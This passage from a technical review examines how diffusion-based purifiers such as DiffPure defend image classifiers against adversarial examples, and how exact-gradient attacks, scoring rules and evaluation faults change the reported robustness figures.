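The last five are diffusion purifiers. Against DiffPure, attacking with the identity raises the error rate by only 11 points over no attack, while the real gradient raises it by 59. MimicDiffusion and SSNI are exceptions, since the identity does fairly well against both. The attacker's purifier was a diffusion model in every row, so the high figures for the filters and JPEG show that the resulting perturbations pass easily through filters and compression, not that the identity is an accurate gradient for them. For JPEG, the 2018 attack is more direct evidence.

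The last column also means that an attacker doesn't need the exact purifier a system uses, only a similar enough one. When Wang and colleagues computed the perturbations through a mean filter instead, they fooled the DiffPure pipeline in only 7.4% of cases.

### A gradient through a hundred denoising steps

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) explains why the real gradient is hard to obtain. A U-Net has tens of layers and DiffPure runs it a hundred times or more, so the gradient has to pass through thousands of layers. Backpropagation normally keeps every layer's intermediate values in memory until it has used them, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of denoising steps and soon exceeds what a graphics card has.

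Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method in their tests of DiffPure. This method treats denoising as a differential equation and solves a second equation for the gradient, without storing all the intermediate values. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver's accuracy.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* gives an example of how misleading the adjoint method can be. The example is SODEF, a defence without a diffusion model whose designers had also tested it with the adjoint method. The classifier alone had a robust accuracy of 53.7%. With SODEF, its robust accuracy was 57.8% when the attack used adjoint gradients but 49.3% when the attack used ordinary backpropagation, so the defence made the classifier less robust.

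The same paper proposes a surrogate process, which removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. With 10 steps instead of 100, ordinary backpropagation fits into memory. The attacker computes the perturbation on this shorter process and then tests it on the full one. Although the gradient comes from a slightly different purifier, the attack left DiffPure's robust accuracy 27 points lower than an attack using the adjoint method did.

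Checkpointing gives the exact gradient of the full purifier. Kang and colleagues say they were the first to use it against diffusion purification. The program runs the purifier once and saves only the image after each denoising step. It then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time from the saved image. If x′_t is the image at time t of the reverse process and r is the denoising step that turns x′_{t+1} into x′_t, the chain rule gives

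$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_{t+1}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_t}\,\frac{\partial r(x'_{t+1})}{\partial x'_{t+1}}$$

After each step, the program discards that step's intermediate values, so it never holds more than one step's values in memory. The saved images take up little space. This method adds roughly one extra run of the purifier.

Exact gradients are still slow to compute. In *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024), one gradient for a CIFAR-10 image, averaged over 10 purifications, took about 17 seconds on an A100 graphics card. At that rate, a 100-step attack can take 28 minutes per image, and attacking 256 images would take five days if no attack succeeded early.

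### Faults in the gradient code

Checkpointing is exact only if every recomputed step matches the original one. Kassis and colleagues found faults in the existing implementations and wrote their own, called DiffGrad. They describe these problems:

- Earlier attacks averaged over too few purifications, usually 10 to 20. On a CIFAR-10 image, the gradient kept getting steadier up to about 64. Standard attack software purifies the copies one after another, which would take about 36 minutes for a single gradient over 128 copies. DiffGrad processes them together in 53 seconds.
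- A widely used software library stores the time t in a different number format from the one that checkpointing code may use. The rounding errors add up, so the recomputed steps call the diffusion model at slightly different times from the original ones.
- Some code draws new random noise when it recomputes a step. This hardly matters for DiffPure, because the noise is simply added and drops out of the derivative. It can matter for purifiers that use randomness in other parts of the calculation.
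- Guided purifiers pull the image back towards the input at every step. The input then affects the result directly at each step, as well as through the starting image, and earlier code left these extra paths out of the gradient.
- The code for DiffHammer, a later attack on diffusion purifiers, ran the purifier with small steps but computed gradients as if the steps were twice as long.

The missing guidance paths matter most for MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Without those paths, the attacker has no useful gradient and the defence looks very strong. Guidance is often itself a gradient, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives, which standard software doesn't track by default.

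Kassis and colleagues measured the size of these errors relative to the true gradient:

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\lVert \nabla_{\text{true}} - \nabla_{\text{faulty}}\rVert}{\lVert \nabla_{\text{true}}\rVert}$$

With mismatched times, the relative error was above 90% at a depth of t* = 0.03 and reached 100% at 0.1, the usual depth for CIFAR-10. They interpret this as a gradient almost at right angles to the correct one, but the error alone doesn't establish that. A faulty gradient of the correct length at right angles would have an error of 141%. An error of 100% could mean a gradient of the correct length at an angle of 60 degrees, or one that has shrunk to almost nothing. Each of these would weaken an attack, but not equally. They measured this on a single image, so the result shows that the fault can be serious, but not how serious it usually is.

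DiffGrad includes a check that compares every recomputed image with the saved one. An exact match rules out wrong times and wrong noise. The check can't reveal missing guidance paths, because leaving a path out of the gradient doesn't change the images. A match is therefore reassuring for DiffPure but not sufficient for a guided purifier.

### Does the attack steer the diffusion model?

Kassis and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect attacks with exact gradients to work. They start from a formula by Chaowei Xiao and colleagues for the probability that an input x leads to the purified image x̂:

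$$\Pr(\hat{x}\mid x) \;\propto\; p(\hat{x})\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{a\,\lVert \hat{x}-x\rVert^2}{2(1-a)}\right)$$

Here p is the density of natural images and a is the factor from the forward process at depth t*. A likely output must be natural and close to the input, which seems to rule out most adversarial images. Kassis and colleagues object that the formula assumes a perfect score function. The real score function is a neural network, and attackers can exploit its errors.

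Their theorem concerns Q(x), the probability that the pipeline gives a wrong label. Let τ be the whole sequence of images in the reverse process, ending in x̂. Then

$$Q(x) = \int \Pr(\text{not } y \mid \hat{x})\;p(\tau\mid x)\,d\tau, \qquad \nabla_x Q(x) = \int \Pr(\text{not } y\mid \hat{x})\;\nabla_x\,p(\tau\mid x)\,d\tau$$

The first factor doesn't depend on x once x̂ is given, so only the second contributes to the gradient. In this view, the attacker makes sequences that end in misclassified images more likely, and the classifier only determines which sequences those are. Kassis and colleagues conclude that the attack targets the score model rather than the classifier.

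They then rewrite the same gradient in a form that a program can compute. The purifier's random numbers ξ don't depend on x. If M_y is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label,

$$\nabla_x Q(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\nabla_x M_y(f_{\xi}(x))\big]$$

The attacker uses the ordinary expectation-over-transformation (EOT) gradient through the whole pipeline. Averaging the gradient over N runs gives an unbiased estimate whose variance falls in proportion to 1/N. A standard attack with exact gradients therefore already pushes the purifier towards harmful outputs, without a special loss function.

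The theorem holds for any smooth random step in front of a classifier and doesn't involve the perturbation budget. It therefore doesn't guarantee that a successful perturbation exists or that gradient steps will find one. For example, it also holds for a purifier that replaces every image with the same grey picture plus noise, but the gradient would be zero and the attack would achieve nothing.

The claim that the attack targets the score model is also partly a matter of description. Kassis and colleagues write that the attack modifies the score model's parameters, but the weights stay fixed and only the images passing through the model change. By the chain rule, the second form of the gradient contains the classifier's gradient, so we could equally say that the attack targets both networks. An attacker may not need errors in the score model. Changing the input x in Xiao and colleagues' formula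 shifts probability from some natural images to others, and every real classifier mislabels some natural images. The evidence that diffusion purification is weak comes from the experiments, where robust accuracy falls sharply once the gradients are computed correctly.

### What DiffAttack and DiffHammer add

Kang and colleagues expected the ordinary gradient to vanish or explode on its way through thousands of layers. Their attack, DiffAttack, therefore adds a second objective at points along the way. If x_t is the noisy image at time t of the forward process and x′_t is its counterpart in the reverse process, the attack also tries to increase

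$$L_{\text{dev}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[w(t)\;\mathbb{E}\,d(x_t,\,x'_t)\big]$$

where d is a distance and w(t) a weight. The aim is to make the diffusion model reconstruct the image badly. They considered using the classifier at the intermediate steps, but it had trained on clean images and couldn't give useful gradients for noisy ones. They prove a bound that links a large mismatch between the two processes to errors in the estimated score.

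However, a bad reconstruction doesn't always lead to a wrong label. Yuezhang and Wei found that purification moved images far from their originals, yet the classifier still recognised most of the clean ones. The extra objective can therefore use up part of the attacker's budget on changes that don't affect the label.

According to Kassis and colleagues, DiffHammer, by Kaibo Wang and colleagues (2024), assumes that only some of the purifier's random paths are vulnerable to a perturbation and that gradients from the others mislead the attack. It therefore concentrates on the vulnerable paths. Kassis and colleagues argue that this division isn't fixed, because changing the input can also change which paths are vulnerable.

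They tested plain gradients, DiffAttack and DiffHammer on 256 CIFAR-10 images, using the same corrected gradients for all three, and counted an attack as successful if it fooled the classifier in a majority of ten purifications. On DiffPure, DiffAttack fooled the same number of images as plain gradients, and DiffHammer fooled three more. On a guided purifier, DiffAttack fooled six more images than plain gradients, and DiffHammer fooled 22 fewer. On ImageNet, DiffAttack fooled about 24 fewer images out of 256 than plain gradients. Much of the earlier advantage of DiffAttack and DiffHammer therefore seems to have come from faulty gradients in the attacks they were compared with.

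The results are less clear when a single error in ten purifications counts as a successful attack. By that rule, DiffHammer fooled DiffPure on 18 more of the 256 images than plain gradients did. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to random variation, but this one is rather large for chance alone. A method that looks for vulnerable paths could well have an advantage when one bad path is enough, even if it has none against a majority vote.

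### Why smooth changes survive

An attack on individual pixels usually produces a grainy pattern in which neighbouring pixels change in different directions. Kassis and colleagues argue that the purifier's noise easily hides such patterns, but that smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels survive.

Since the noise is equally strong at every spatial frequency, the difference has to come from the reverse process. In the simple Gaussian model of the previous section, suppose that natural images have variance σ² along a certain pattern. We can calculate that adding noise and removing it again keeps this fraction of a perturbation along that pattern:

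$$\frac{a\,\sigma^2}{a\,\sigma^2 + (1-a)}$$

At t* = 0.1, a is about 0.9. If σ² = 10, as it might for a broad change of shading, 99% of the perturbation survives. If σ² = 0.01, as for a fine grain that rarely occurs in photographs, only 8% survives. Fog survives purification for the same reason as the change of shading.

An attacker needs a smooth change that survives purification and also changes the predicted label, but classifiers tolerate many smooth changes, such as a slightly brighter picture. Smooth changes can also be easier to see than grain of the same strength. The low-frequency attack of Kassis and colleagues therefore drops the limit on each colour value and instead limits LPIPS, a measure of visual difference based on a neural network's internal responses. The attack left almost no robust accuracy even under majority voting, but that result can't be compared directly with results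 for a limit of 8/255 on each colour value.

Wang and colleagues compared their pixel-based attack with a version of DiffBreak limited to the same average LPIPS distance. The DiffBreak version caused errors on 49.6% of images without a purifier and 53.0% with DiffPure, so purification removed none of its effect. The pixel-based attack's error rate fell from 87.6% to 63.6% with DiffPure, but was still the higher of the two. These results fit the argument about smooth changes, although the comparison didn't isolate smoothness from the other differences between the attacks.

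## How much of the reported robustness survives a correct test?

Nie and colleagues first reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. In four later evaluations with better attacks, it was between 46% and 48%. Kassis and colleagues then measured 17.19% when they counted a single error in ten purifications as a failure, and 39.45% when they took the majority vote over ten as the label. These last two figures differ only in how they count errors, so the reported accuracies don't all measure the same thing.

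### Better attacks on the same defence

Nie and colleagues attacked DiffPure with AutoAttack, a widely used package of four attacks for testing classifiers, and with approximate gradients from the adjoint method. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* reports that DiffPure's accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack but only 46.84% under projected gradient descent (PGD). The PGD attack took 200 steps, averaged gradients over 20 purifications per step, and computed them through a shortened version of the purifier. The paper notes that AutoAttack may not suit random defences and recommends PGD with averaging.

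Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, kept those numbers of steps and purifications but used the exact gradient, and measured 45.83% on 512 images. Doubling the steps gave 46.16% and doubling the purifications per step gave 45.64%, both within the variation between runs of about 1.3 points. This is good evidence that more computation wouldn't improve this attack, though a different attack might still do better. Attacking a single image takes 400,000 passes through the diffusion model's U-Net, which helps explain why earlier tests used less computation.

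Two other attacks gave similar results. DiffAttack, by Kang and colleagues, left 46.88% robust accuracy, and Kassis and colleagues measured 48.05% using only ten attack steps but averaging gradients over 128 purifications. Some exact-gradient attacks were less effective. Kassis and colleagues quote 62.11% from a study by Liu and colleagues and blame the higher figure on faults in its gradient code. Li, Sun and colleagues quote 53.52% from another study, which they say used too few steps or too few purifications.

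The next table compares the main results for DiffPure. WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16 are both WideResNets, or widened residual networks, and WRN-70-16 is the larger.

| Evaluation | Classifier | What counts as a failure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | Error in one purification | 70.64% |
| *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* | WRN-28-10 | Error in one purification | 46.84% |
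| Kang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | Error in one purification | 46.88% |
| Li, Sun and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | Error in one purification | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 10 steps | WRN-28-10 | Error in one purification | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 20 steps | WRN-28-10 | Any error in 20 purifications of the final image | 30.86% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 100 steps | WRN-70-16 | Any error in 10 purifications, checked at every step | 17.19% |
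| Kassis and colleagues, 100 steps | WRN-70-16 | Wrong majority among 10 purifications | 39.45% |

The big differences come from the attack and the definition of a failure. The change of classifier probably explains little. Kassis and colleagues repeated the 20-purification test with WRN-70-16 and measured 35.16%, about four points more than with WRN-28-10.

### What counts as a failure

Because DiffPure is random, let p be the probability that one purification of a given image leads to a wrong label. If the runs are independent, the image fails with these probabilities:

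$$\text{one test: } p \qquad\quad \text{worst of } N:\ 1-(1-p)^N \qquad\quad \text{majority of } N:\ \sum_{k>N/2}\binom{N}{k}p^k(1-p)^{N-k}$$

For a majority vote, the formula counts an image as failed only if more than half of the purifications give a wrong label. We can calculate how much the choice of rule matters:

| Error probability p | Worst of 10 | Majority of 10 | Majority of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
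| 0.01 | 0.10 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.006 | about 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.99 |

Suppose p is the chance that a single run misclassifies an image. An image with p = 0.2 almost always fails under worst-of-ten, where one error in ten runs counts as a failure, but almost never fails under a majority vote. Voting helps only while the correct label is the more likely one, so at p = 0.6 adding votes makes a wrong answer more certain.

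The scoring rule can matter as much as the attack. When Kassis and colleagues attacked DiffPure with BPDA, which approximates the purifier as the identity, its robust accuracy was 32.81% under worst-of-ten scoring but 72.27% under a majority vote, close to the original 70.64%.

Worst-of-ten scoring lowers accuracy even without an attack. Wang, Fu and colleagues found in *DiffHammer* that DiffPure's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 90.98% averaged over purifications, but 76.56% when all ten had to be correct. Kassis and colleagues compared their worst-of-ten accuracy under attack, 17.19%, with a clean accuracy of 89.06% calculated from one purification per image. A fairer baseline is probably closer to 77%, though the attack still causes most of the drop.

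The worst-of-ten score of 17.19% is a pessimistic estimate for a system that locks users out after ten attempts. Kassis and colleagues purify the image ten times after every attack step and stop at the first error, so an image that survives 100 steps has passed up to 1,000 purifications. Suppose p is 0.01 at every step. The image would then survive ten submissions about 90% of the time, but would have almost no chance of surviving 1,000. An attacker can try many perturbations offline, but an image that causes an error there by chance may not cause one on the defender's next run.

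Majority votes can fail by luck too if the attack stops at the first wrong majority. If each purification has a p = 0.2 chance of being misclassified, a vote over ten purifications has a 0.6% chance of failing, but the chance that at least one of 100 independent votes fails is about 47%. Larger votes fail by luck less often, which may partly explain why DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy rose from 39.45% with ten purifications per vote to 47.72% with 128, even though the attack on the larger vote used steadier gradients.

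Worst-of-N accuracy fell from 35.16% with one purification per step to 17.19% with ten, and was 17.58% with 128. Kassis and colleagues write that this accuracy consistently declines with N, but it was higher by one image with 128 purifications than with ten. About one image in six seems to resist this attack almost completely. DiffHammer with corrected gradients, a stronger attack, succeeds on some of those images and lowered worst-of-ten accuracy to 10.16%.

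Small test sets limit the precision of all these figures. For an observed accuracy q on n images, the usual approximate 95% margin is

$$\pm\,1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

With q = 0.1719 and n = 256, the margin is 4.6 percentage points, giving a range of about 12.6% to 21.8%. For the majority-vote result of 39.45%, the margin is 6.0 points. These margins account only for the choice of images, not the possibility of a stronger attack. Kassis and colleagues give no error bars, citing the amount of compute the attacks require.

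### Guided purifiers and ImageNet

The guided purifier GDMP lost even more of its reported robustness. Its designers measured 90.06% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an attack that ignored the purifier, and 75.59% with BPDA. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* reports 24.06% with an attack that computed gradients through a shortened purification process, and Kassis and colleagues reached 19.53% with exact gradients. All four results are based on one purification per image.

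GDMP has slightly higher clean accuracy than DiffPure, but it pulls the result towards the attacked input, which probably also preserves some of the perturbation. In a separate comparison using the same attack on both, Li, Sun and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 22.07% for a guided version and 42.2% for DiffPure.

MimicDiffusion's original robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67% with WRN-28-10. When Kassis and colleagues included the guidance in the attacker's gradient, it fell to 2.73% under worst-of-128. That comparison changes both the attack and the counting rule, and worst-of-128 is extremely strict because one unlucky purification can decide the result. The majority vote over 128 purifications is more informative. It gave 25.78%, so most of the original robustness disappeared even under a rule that favours the defender. With WRN-70-16, accuracy fell from 92.26% to 4.3% under worst-of-128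 and 27.73% under the majority vote.

The next table shows Kassis and colleagues' results for AutoAttack with exact gradients, with perturbation limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The last column is for their low-frequency attack, which has a different limit. DeiT-S is a small vision transformer. N is the number of purifications behind each decision.

| Pipeline | N | Worst of N | Majority of N | Majority of N, low-frequency attack |
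|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DiffPure, WRN-70-16 | 128 | 17.58% | 47.72% | 3.13% |
| CIFAR-10, GDMP, WRN-70-16 | 128 | 5.47% | 32.81% | 0.39% |
| CIFAR-10, MimicDiffusion, WRN-28-10 | 128 | 2.73% | 25.78% | not tested |
| ImageNet, DiffPure, WRN-50-2 | 8 | 12.11% | 29.69% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, DiffPure, DeiT-S | 8 | 21.09% | 32.81% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, GDMP, DeiT-S | 8 | 20.70% | 32.83% | 0.39% |

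With ten purifications instead of 128, GDMP scored 7.03% under worst-of-ten and 16.8% by majority vote on CIFAR-10. The majority-vote score is about half the 32.81% in the table, so the number of purifications in the vote can make a large difference.

We can't conclude from the table that purification is weaker on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, because the ImageNet budget is half as large, the votes are much smaller, and clean accuracy is lower (77.02% for DiffPure with WRN-50-2, compared with 92.19% on CIFAR-10). On both datasets, majority-vote accuracy is well under two thirds of clean accuracy, and worst-of-N accuracy is much lower still.

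### The low-frequency attack has a different budget

No purifier in the low-frequency test kept more than 3.13% accuracy, even with majority voting. This attack limits the LPIPS distance instead of the change to each colour value, and it pays a penalty when the distance exceeds 0.05:

$$c\,\max\{\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x')-0.05,\;0\}$$

Here x is the original image, x′ the attacked one and c a large constant. Kassis and colleagues discard any result that exceeds the limit.

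They chose 0.05 because earlier work on removing image watermarks had found that changes below it were hard to see. They describe their changes as imperceptible, and their published examples are consistent with this, but they ran no new study with human viewers. Because the attack optimises directly against LPIPS, it could find changes that score low on LPIPS but that people would notice. Earlier viewer studies of other kinds of change wouldn't necessarily rule this out.

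A more basic objection is that a limit of 0.05 in LPIPS isn't equivalent to 8/255 per colour value. A broad change of shading could exceed 8 levels at every pixel and still have a small LPIPS distance. The fall from 47.72% to 3.13% therefore reflects both a better direction of attack and a different limit on the attacker. Kassis and colleagues also attacked DiffPure placed in front of an adversarially trained WRN-28-10, and accuracy fell to 0.78%. They take this as evidence that adversarial training generalises poorly to unfamiliar attacks. It could equally mean that the limit is loose enough for an attack to defeat almost any current classifier.

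Testing with attacks limited by LPIPS distance is relevant to security because real attackers have no reason to stay within a pixel limit. But the results don't change the robustness measured at a pixel limit of 8/255, so a paper that reports 45% at that limit and another that reports 3% at LPIPS 0.05 could both be correct.

### Is randomness a real defence?

Under the strictest scoring, randomness mostly counts as a weakness, because each new purification is another chance for an error. Defenders reasonably object that an attacker who cannot predict the noise has to find a perturbation that works across many runs, and such perturbations are much harder to find.

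*Stochastic Security* (2020), which studied a purifier that takes many small random steps, argues that the defence to test is the average prediction. If T(x) is the randomly purified image and f the classifier, this is

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{T(x)}\big[f(T(x))\big]$$

F always gives the same answer for the same image, even though T is random. In practice, the defender estimates F from a finite number of purifications. The paper recommends using enough of them for an accurate estimate before counting an attack as successful. Evaluations at the time typically used 10 to 30 purifications. By the paper's standard, worst-of-N counts too many chance errors as successful attacks.

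DiffPure usually purifies an image once and accepts the result. Wang, Fu and colleagues note that an attacker trying to log in needs only one success and can resubmit the same image. They prove that a single test overestimates robustness against M submissions, and that an unbiased estimate requires at least M purifications. If each submission of an image fools the model with probability p, the defense withstands all M with probability (1 − p)^M, but a single test gives 1 − p on average. With p = 0.2 and M = 10, these values are 0.11 and 0.80. On DiffPure, they found that 46.3% of attacked images failed on some runs but not others, and that a single test overstated robustness against ten submissions by 17.9 points.

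How many submissions to allow depends on the system. A login page can block a user after ten attempts, but Kassis and colleagues note that spam and phishing filters often keep no record of earlier attempts, so an attacker can continue indefinitely. Storing the first answer for each image would stop exact resubmission, but the attacker could change one pixel slightly to get a new run. Majority voting addresses the problem more directly. With 128 votes, most images get the same answer nearly every time, so an attacker gains little by resubmitting.

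Voting over several purified copies also adds less computing time than the number of copies suggests. On an A100 graphics card, Kassis and colleagues needed 5.29 seconds to purify a CIFAR-10 image once, 6.54 seconds for ten copies together, and 26.53 seconds for 128, so a system that can run DiffPure at all can usually run it with ten votes. Clean accuracy rose from 89.06% with one copy to 91.02% with ten and 92.19% with 128.

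Several results suggest that randomness protects less than early tests implied. When Yuezhang and Wei let the attacker use the same random numbers as the defender, robust accuracy was only 23.7%. Nie and colleagues found that a random reverse process was about 31 points more robust than a deterministic one. Li, Sun and colleagues made a similar comparison with a stronger attack and found a gap of less than five points (45.83% and 41.21%). The less random version also had higher clean accuracy, 93.50% compared with 90.49%. The samplers and classifiers in the two studies aren't identical, but much of the earlier gap seems to have come from weak gradients.

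Researchers had reached similar conclusions about simpler defences, such as random resizing. One lesson of *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) is that randomness rarely helps without a principled reason for it. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found that most such defences weren't random enough to withstand even standard projected gradient descent.

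They also describe a trade-off between robustness and invariance. A random transformation can disrupt a perturbation by changing how the classifier responds, but these changes can also cause errors on clean images. Developers can correct those errors by training the classifier to give the same answer under every version of the transformation, but then a perturbation that works for one version is more likely to work for the others, and the randomness loses its value.

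Diffusion purification fits this account only partly. It is far more random than resizing, and the best adversarial perturbations against two runs are almost unrelated. Yet ordinary classifiers still recognise most purified clean images. This combination may be why the defence keeps some robustness under majority voting.

Randomness is more useful against attackers who lack access to gradients. Gao concluded in a talk on the 2022 work that it still makes black-box attacks harder. Li, Sun and colleagues tested this on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos. Three attacks that repeatedly query the system reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy from 98.11% to between 9% and 17%. With DiffPure, accuracy stayed above 92%, compared with 93.93% on clean images. The best adversarially trained classifier scored between 67% and 80% in the same tests.

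These are strong results for DiffPure, but only against attackers who know nothing about the purifier. A black-box attacker may do much better by computing perturbations through a similar purifier, as Wang, Zheng and colleagues did.

### Tests that still leave out the purifier

Transfer attacks still appear in studies from 2026, such as Bai and colleagues' comparison of purification with plain noise. In some applications, a transfer test is the right one. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies perturbations that artists and photographers add to their images to stop AI systems from editing them. Here the attacker is the person who purifies the image to remove this protection. The image's owner has to choose a perturbation before publication and can't know which purifier or editing model somebody will use later.

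Across 2,100 editing tasks and six protection methods, one of Zhao and colleagues' purifiers brought edits of protected images 3 to 6 decibels closer to edits of the clean originals. This is good evidence that existing protections are fragile, but it doesn't show that the same purifier would protect a classifier. None of the perturbations were designed to defeat the purifier, and the researchers say they didn't aim to build the strongest adaptive attack.

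### A protocol for reviewers

A reviewer can check most of these problems from a paper's methods and a small amount of extra data:

1. Require an attack on the complete pipeline, with exact gradients where memory allows. For a guided purifier, the gradient must include the guidance. Transfer results can appear as well, under their own name.
2. Ask for PGD with gradients averaged over at least 20 purifications per step, alongside AutoAttack. The testers should double the steps and the purifications separately until accuracy stops falling.
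3. Fix the deployed decision rule before the attack. If the product purifies once, report one-test accuracy and (1 − p)^M for a realistic number of submissions M. If it votes, use the same number of votes in the test.
4. After the attack has finished, purify each final image again with fresh noise and publish the number of errors per image. Readers can then estimate one-test, worst-of-N and majority-vote scores themselves, without counting the attack's lucky runs.
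5. Apply the same counting rule to clean images, with the same number of purifications.
6. Run one attack with the defender's random numbers known. If accuracy falls sharply, the defence depends on noise that the attacker cannot predict.
7. Give the number of images and a margin of error, and compare defences on the same images. For a score near 40%, a margin of two points takes about 2,300 images.
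8. Report perceptual attacks separately from pixel-limited ones. Include an undefended and an adversarially trained classifier at the same perceptual limit, so that readers can see how demanding the limit is.

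## Can a purifier be built that holds up better?

Fine-tuning a diffusion model on attacked images makes it a somewhat better purifier. Li, Sun and colleagues did this with the Adversarial Diffusion Bridge Model (ADBM). On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, ADBM had 47.7% robust accuracy, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure under the same attack. Reported robust accuracies for other new designs range from 59% to 90%, but most of the higher scores come from weaker attacks.

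The designs change different parts of DiffPure. ADBM changes what the diffusion model learns. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds much more noise and pulls the result back towards the input. FreqPure, from *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025), keeps the coarse patterns of the input. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) replaces the reverse process with a step-by-step search for a more natural image. TARO-2 compares two noise levels as it searches, and TARO-2-AA also uses a network trained on adversarial perturbations.

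The table lists the designers' own tests. The CIFAR-10 classifier is WRN-28-10, except for ADBM, which uses the larger WRN-70-16. The PGD attacks averaged gradients over 20 purifications.

| Purifier | Data and budget | Attack | Images and runs | Gradients | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBM | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, 200 steps | 512, three runs | Whole purifier | 47.7% |
| NADD | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, 200 steps | 512, seven runs | Whole purifier | 59.5% |
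| NADD | ImageNet, 4/255 | AutoAttack | 512, seven runs | Whole purifier | 44.2% |
| FreqPure | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, 200 steps | 512, three runs | Shortened purifier | 59.4% |
| FreqPure | ImageNet, 4/255 | PGD, 20 steps | 512, three runs | Shortened purifier | 59.8% |
| TARO-2 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps | 512 per run | One-step approximation | 88.3% |
| TARO-2 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 128 | Whole purifier | 71.1% |
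| TARO-2-AA | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 128 | Whole purifier | 87.5% |

These scores don't rank the purifiers fairly, because the choice of attack can affect a score more than the choice of purifier. On CIFAR-10, NADD scored 71.1% under AutoAttack but only 59.5% under PGD, and TARO-2 lost 17 points when the attack used full gradients.

### Training on attacked images

DiffPure's diffusion model was trained on noised clean images, but as a purifier it receives noised attacked ones. These two kinds of image still differ at any noise level low enough to keep the picture recognisable. Li, Sun and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model to turn noised attacked images into clean ones.

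Let x be the clean image, δ the perturbation, e the Gaussian noise and T the step at which denoising starts. At step t, the network receives

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,e + \frac{a_T\,(1-a_t)}{\sqrt{a_t}\,(1-a_T)}\,\delta$$

and learns to predict

$$e + \frac{a_T\sqrt{1-a_t}}{(1-a_T)\sqrt{a_t}}\,\delta$$

Each reverse step then removes some of the perturbation along with the noise. With the usual noise schedule and T = 100, we calculate that the coefficient of δ in the input falls from 0.95 at step 100 to 0.26 at step 50 and 0 at the end. Without a perturbation, the method reduces to ordinary diffusion training.

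Training requires perturbations that would fool the classifier after purification. At each training step, the method draws t and e once, estimates the cleaned image in a single pass, and takes three PGD steps that increase the classifier's loss. Keeping t and e fixed avoids averaging over many random runs. The classifier doesn't change during training.

This way of choosing perturbations accounts for most of ADBM's advantage. Averaged over three types of attack, robust accuracy was 53.5% for ADBM and 49.1% for DiffPure. ADBM's robust accuracy fell to about 50% when Li, Sun and colleagues left the classifier out, or redrew t or e during the PGD steps.

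They also prove that the expected squared distance between the purified and clean images is at most a constant times the training loss, so a loss of zero would mean perfect recovery. But the loss can't reach zero, because noise destroys some detail that no network can predict. The bound also assumes that the loss is low on the perturbation being removed, but an attacker can look for a perturbation where the loss is high.

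ADBM needs 30,000 fine-tuning steps, about a tenth of the diffusion model's original training. Once trained, it is fast, and robust accuracy was still 45.7% with a single reverse step. A version trained with one classifier also protected two other classifiers about as well as versions trained for them, so a new classifier may not need a new purifier.

### Adding more noise

On CIFAR-10, NADD adds noise with a standard deviation of 16, on a scale where colour values run from −1 to 1. In the same terms, DiffPure's usual depth corresponds to about 0.34. NADD gets the picture back by mixing each denoised image with a target close to the input. Rearranging the update formula of Nguyen and colleagues gives

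$$x_{\text{new}} = (1-w)\,x_{\text{denoised}} + w\,(x_{\text{input}} + u)$$

Here u is a random change with a Euclidean length between 0.75 and 1, so the targets lie in a shell around the input. Nguyen and colleagues call this shell a ring. The mixing stops when the noise level falls to 0.585, and the diffusion model finishes alone. When they let the mixing continue to the end, robust accuracy was close to zero because the output reproduced the perturbation.

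The weight w is very high. With NADD's settings and the diffusion model's standard maximum noise level of 80, we calculate that w is about 0.95 at noise level 16 and still 0.86 at 0.585, so most of the added noise is gone after two steps. NADD's robustness may come less from the large amount of noise than from the last stage, in which the diffusion model treats a nearly noise-free image as noisy and smooths it strongly. Yuezhang and Wei's reverse-only purifier works similarly and was also more robust than standard purification.

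This would explain why clean accuracy hardly changed when Nguyen and colleagues increased the initial noise, but not why robust accuracy rose with the noise, up to a level of 16. Their theorem doesn't settle this either, because with 38 steps it covers the inner edge of the ring only for radii below about 0.005, and the experiments use a radius of 0.75.

Nguyen and colleagues describe 44.23% on ImageNet as a record for both purification and adversarial training. The previous best purifier in their comparison had 42.15%. That two-point lead is weak evidence because the test used only 512 images, and the choice of images alone gives a margin of error of about 4.3 points. The adversarially trained models in the comparison date from 2019 to 2021, so they are too old to support a claim to a record in 2026. The ImageNet test also used only AutoAttack, which was the weaker attack on CIFAR-10.

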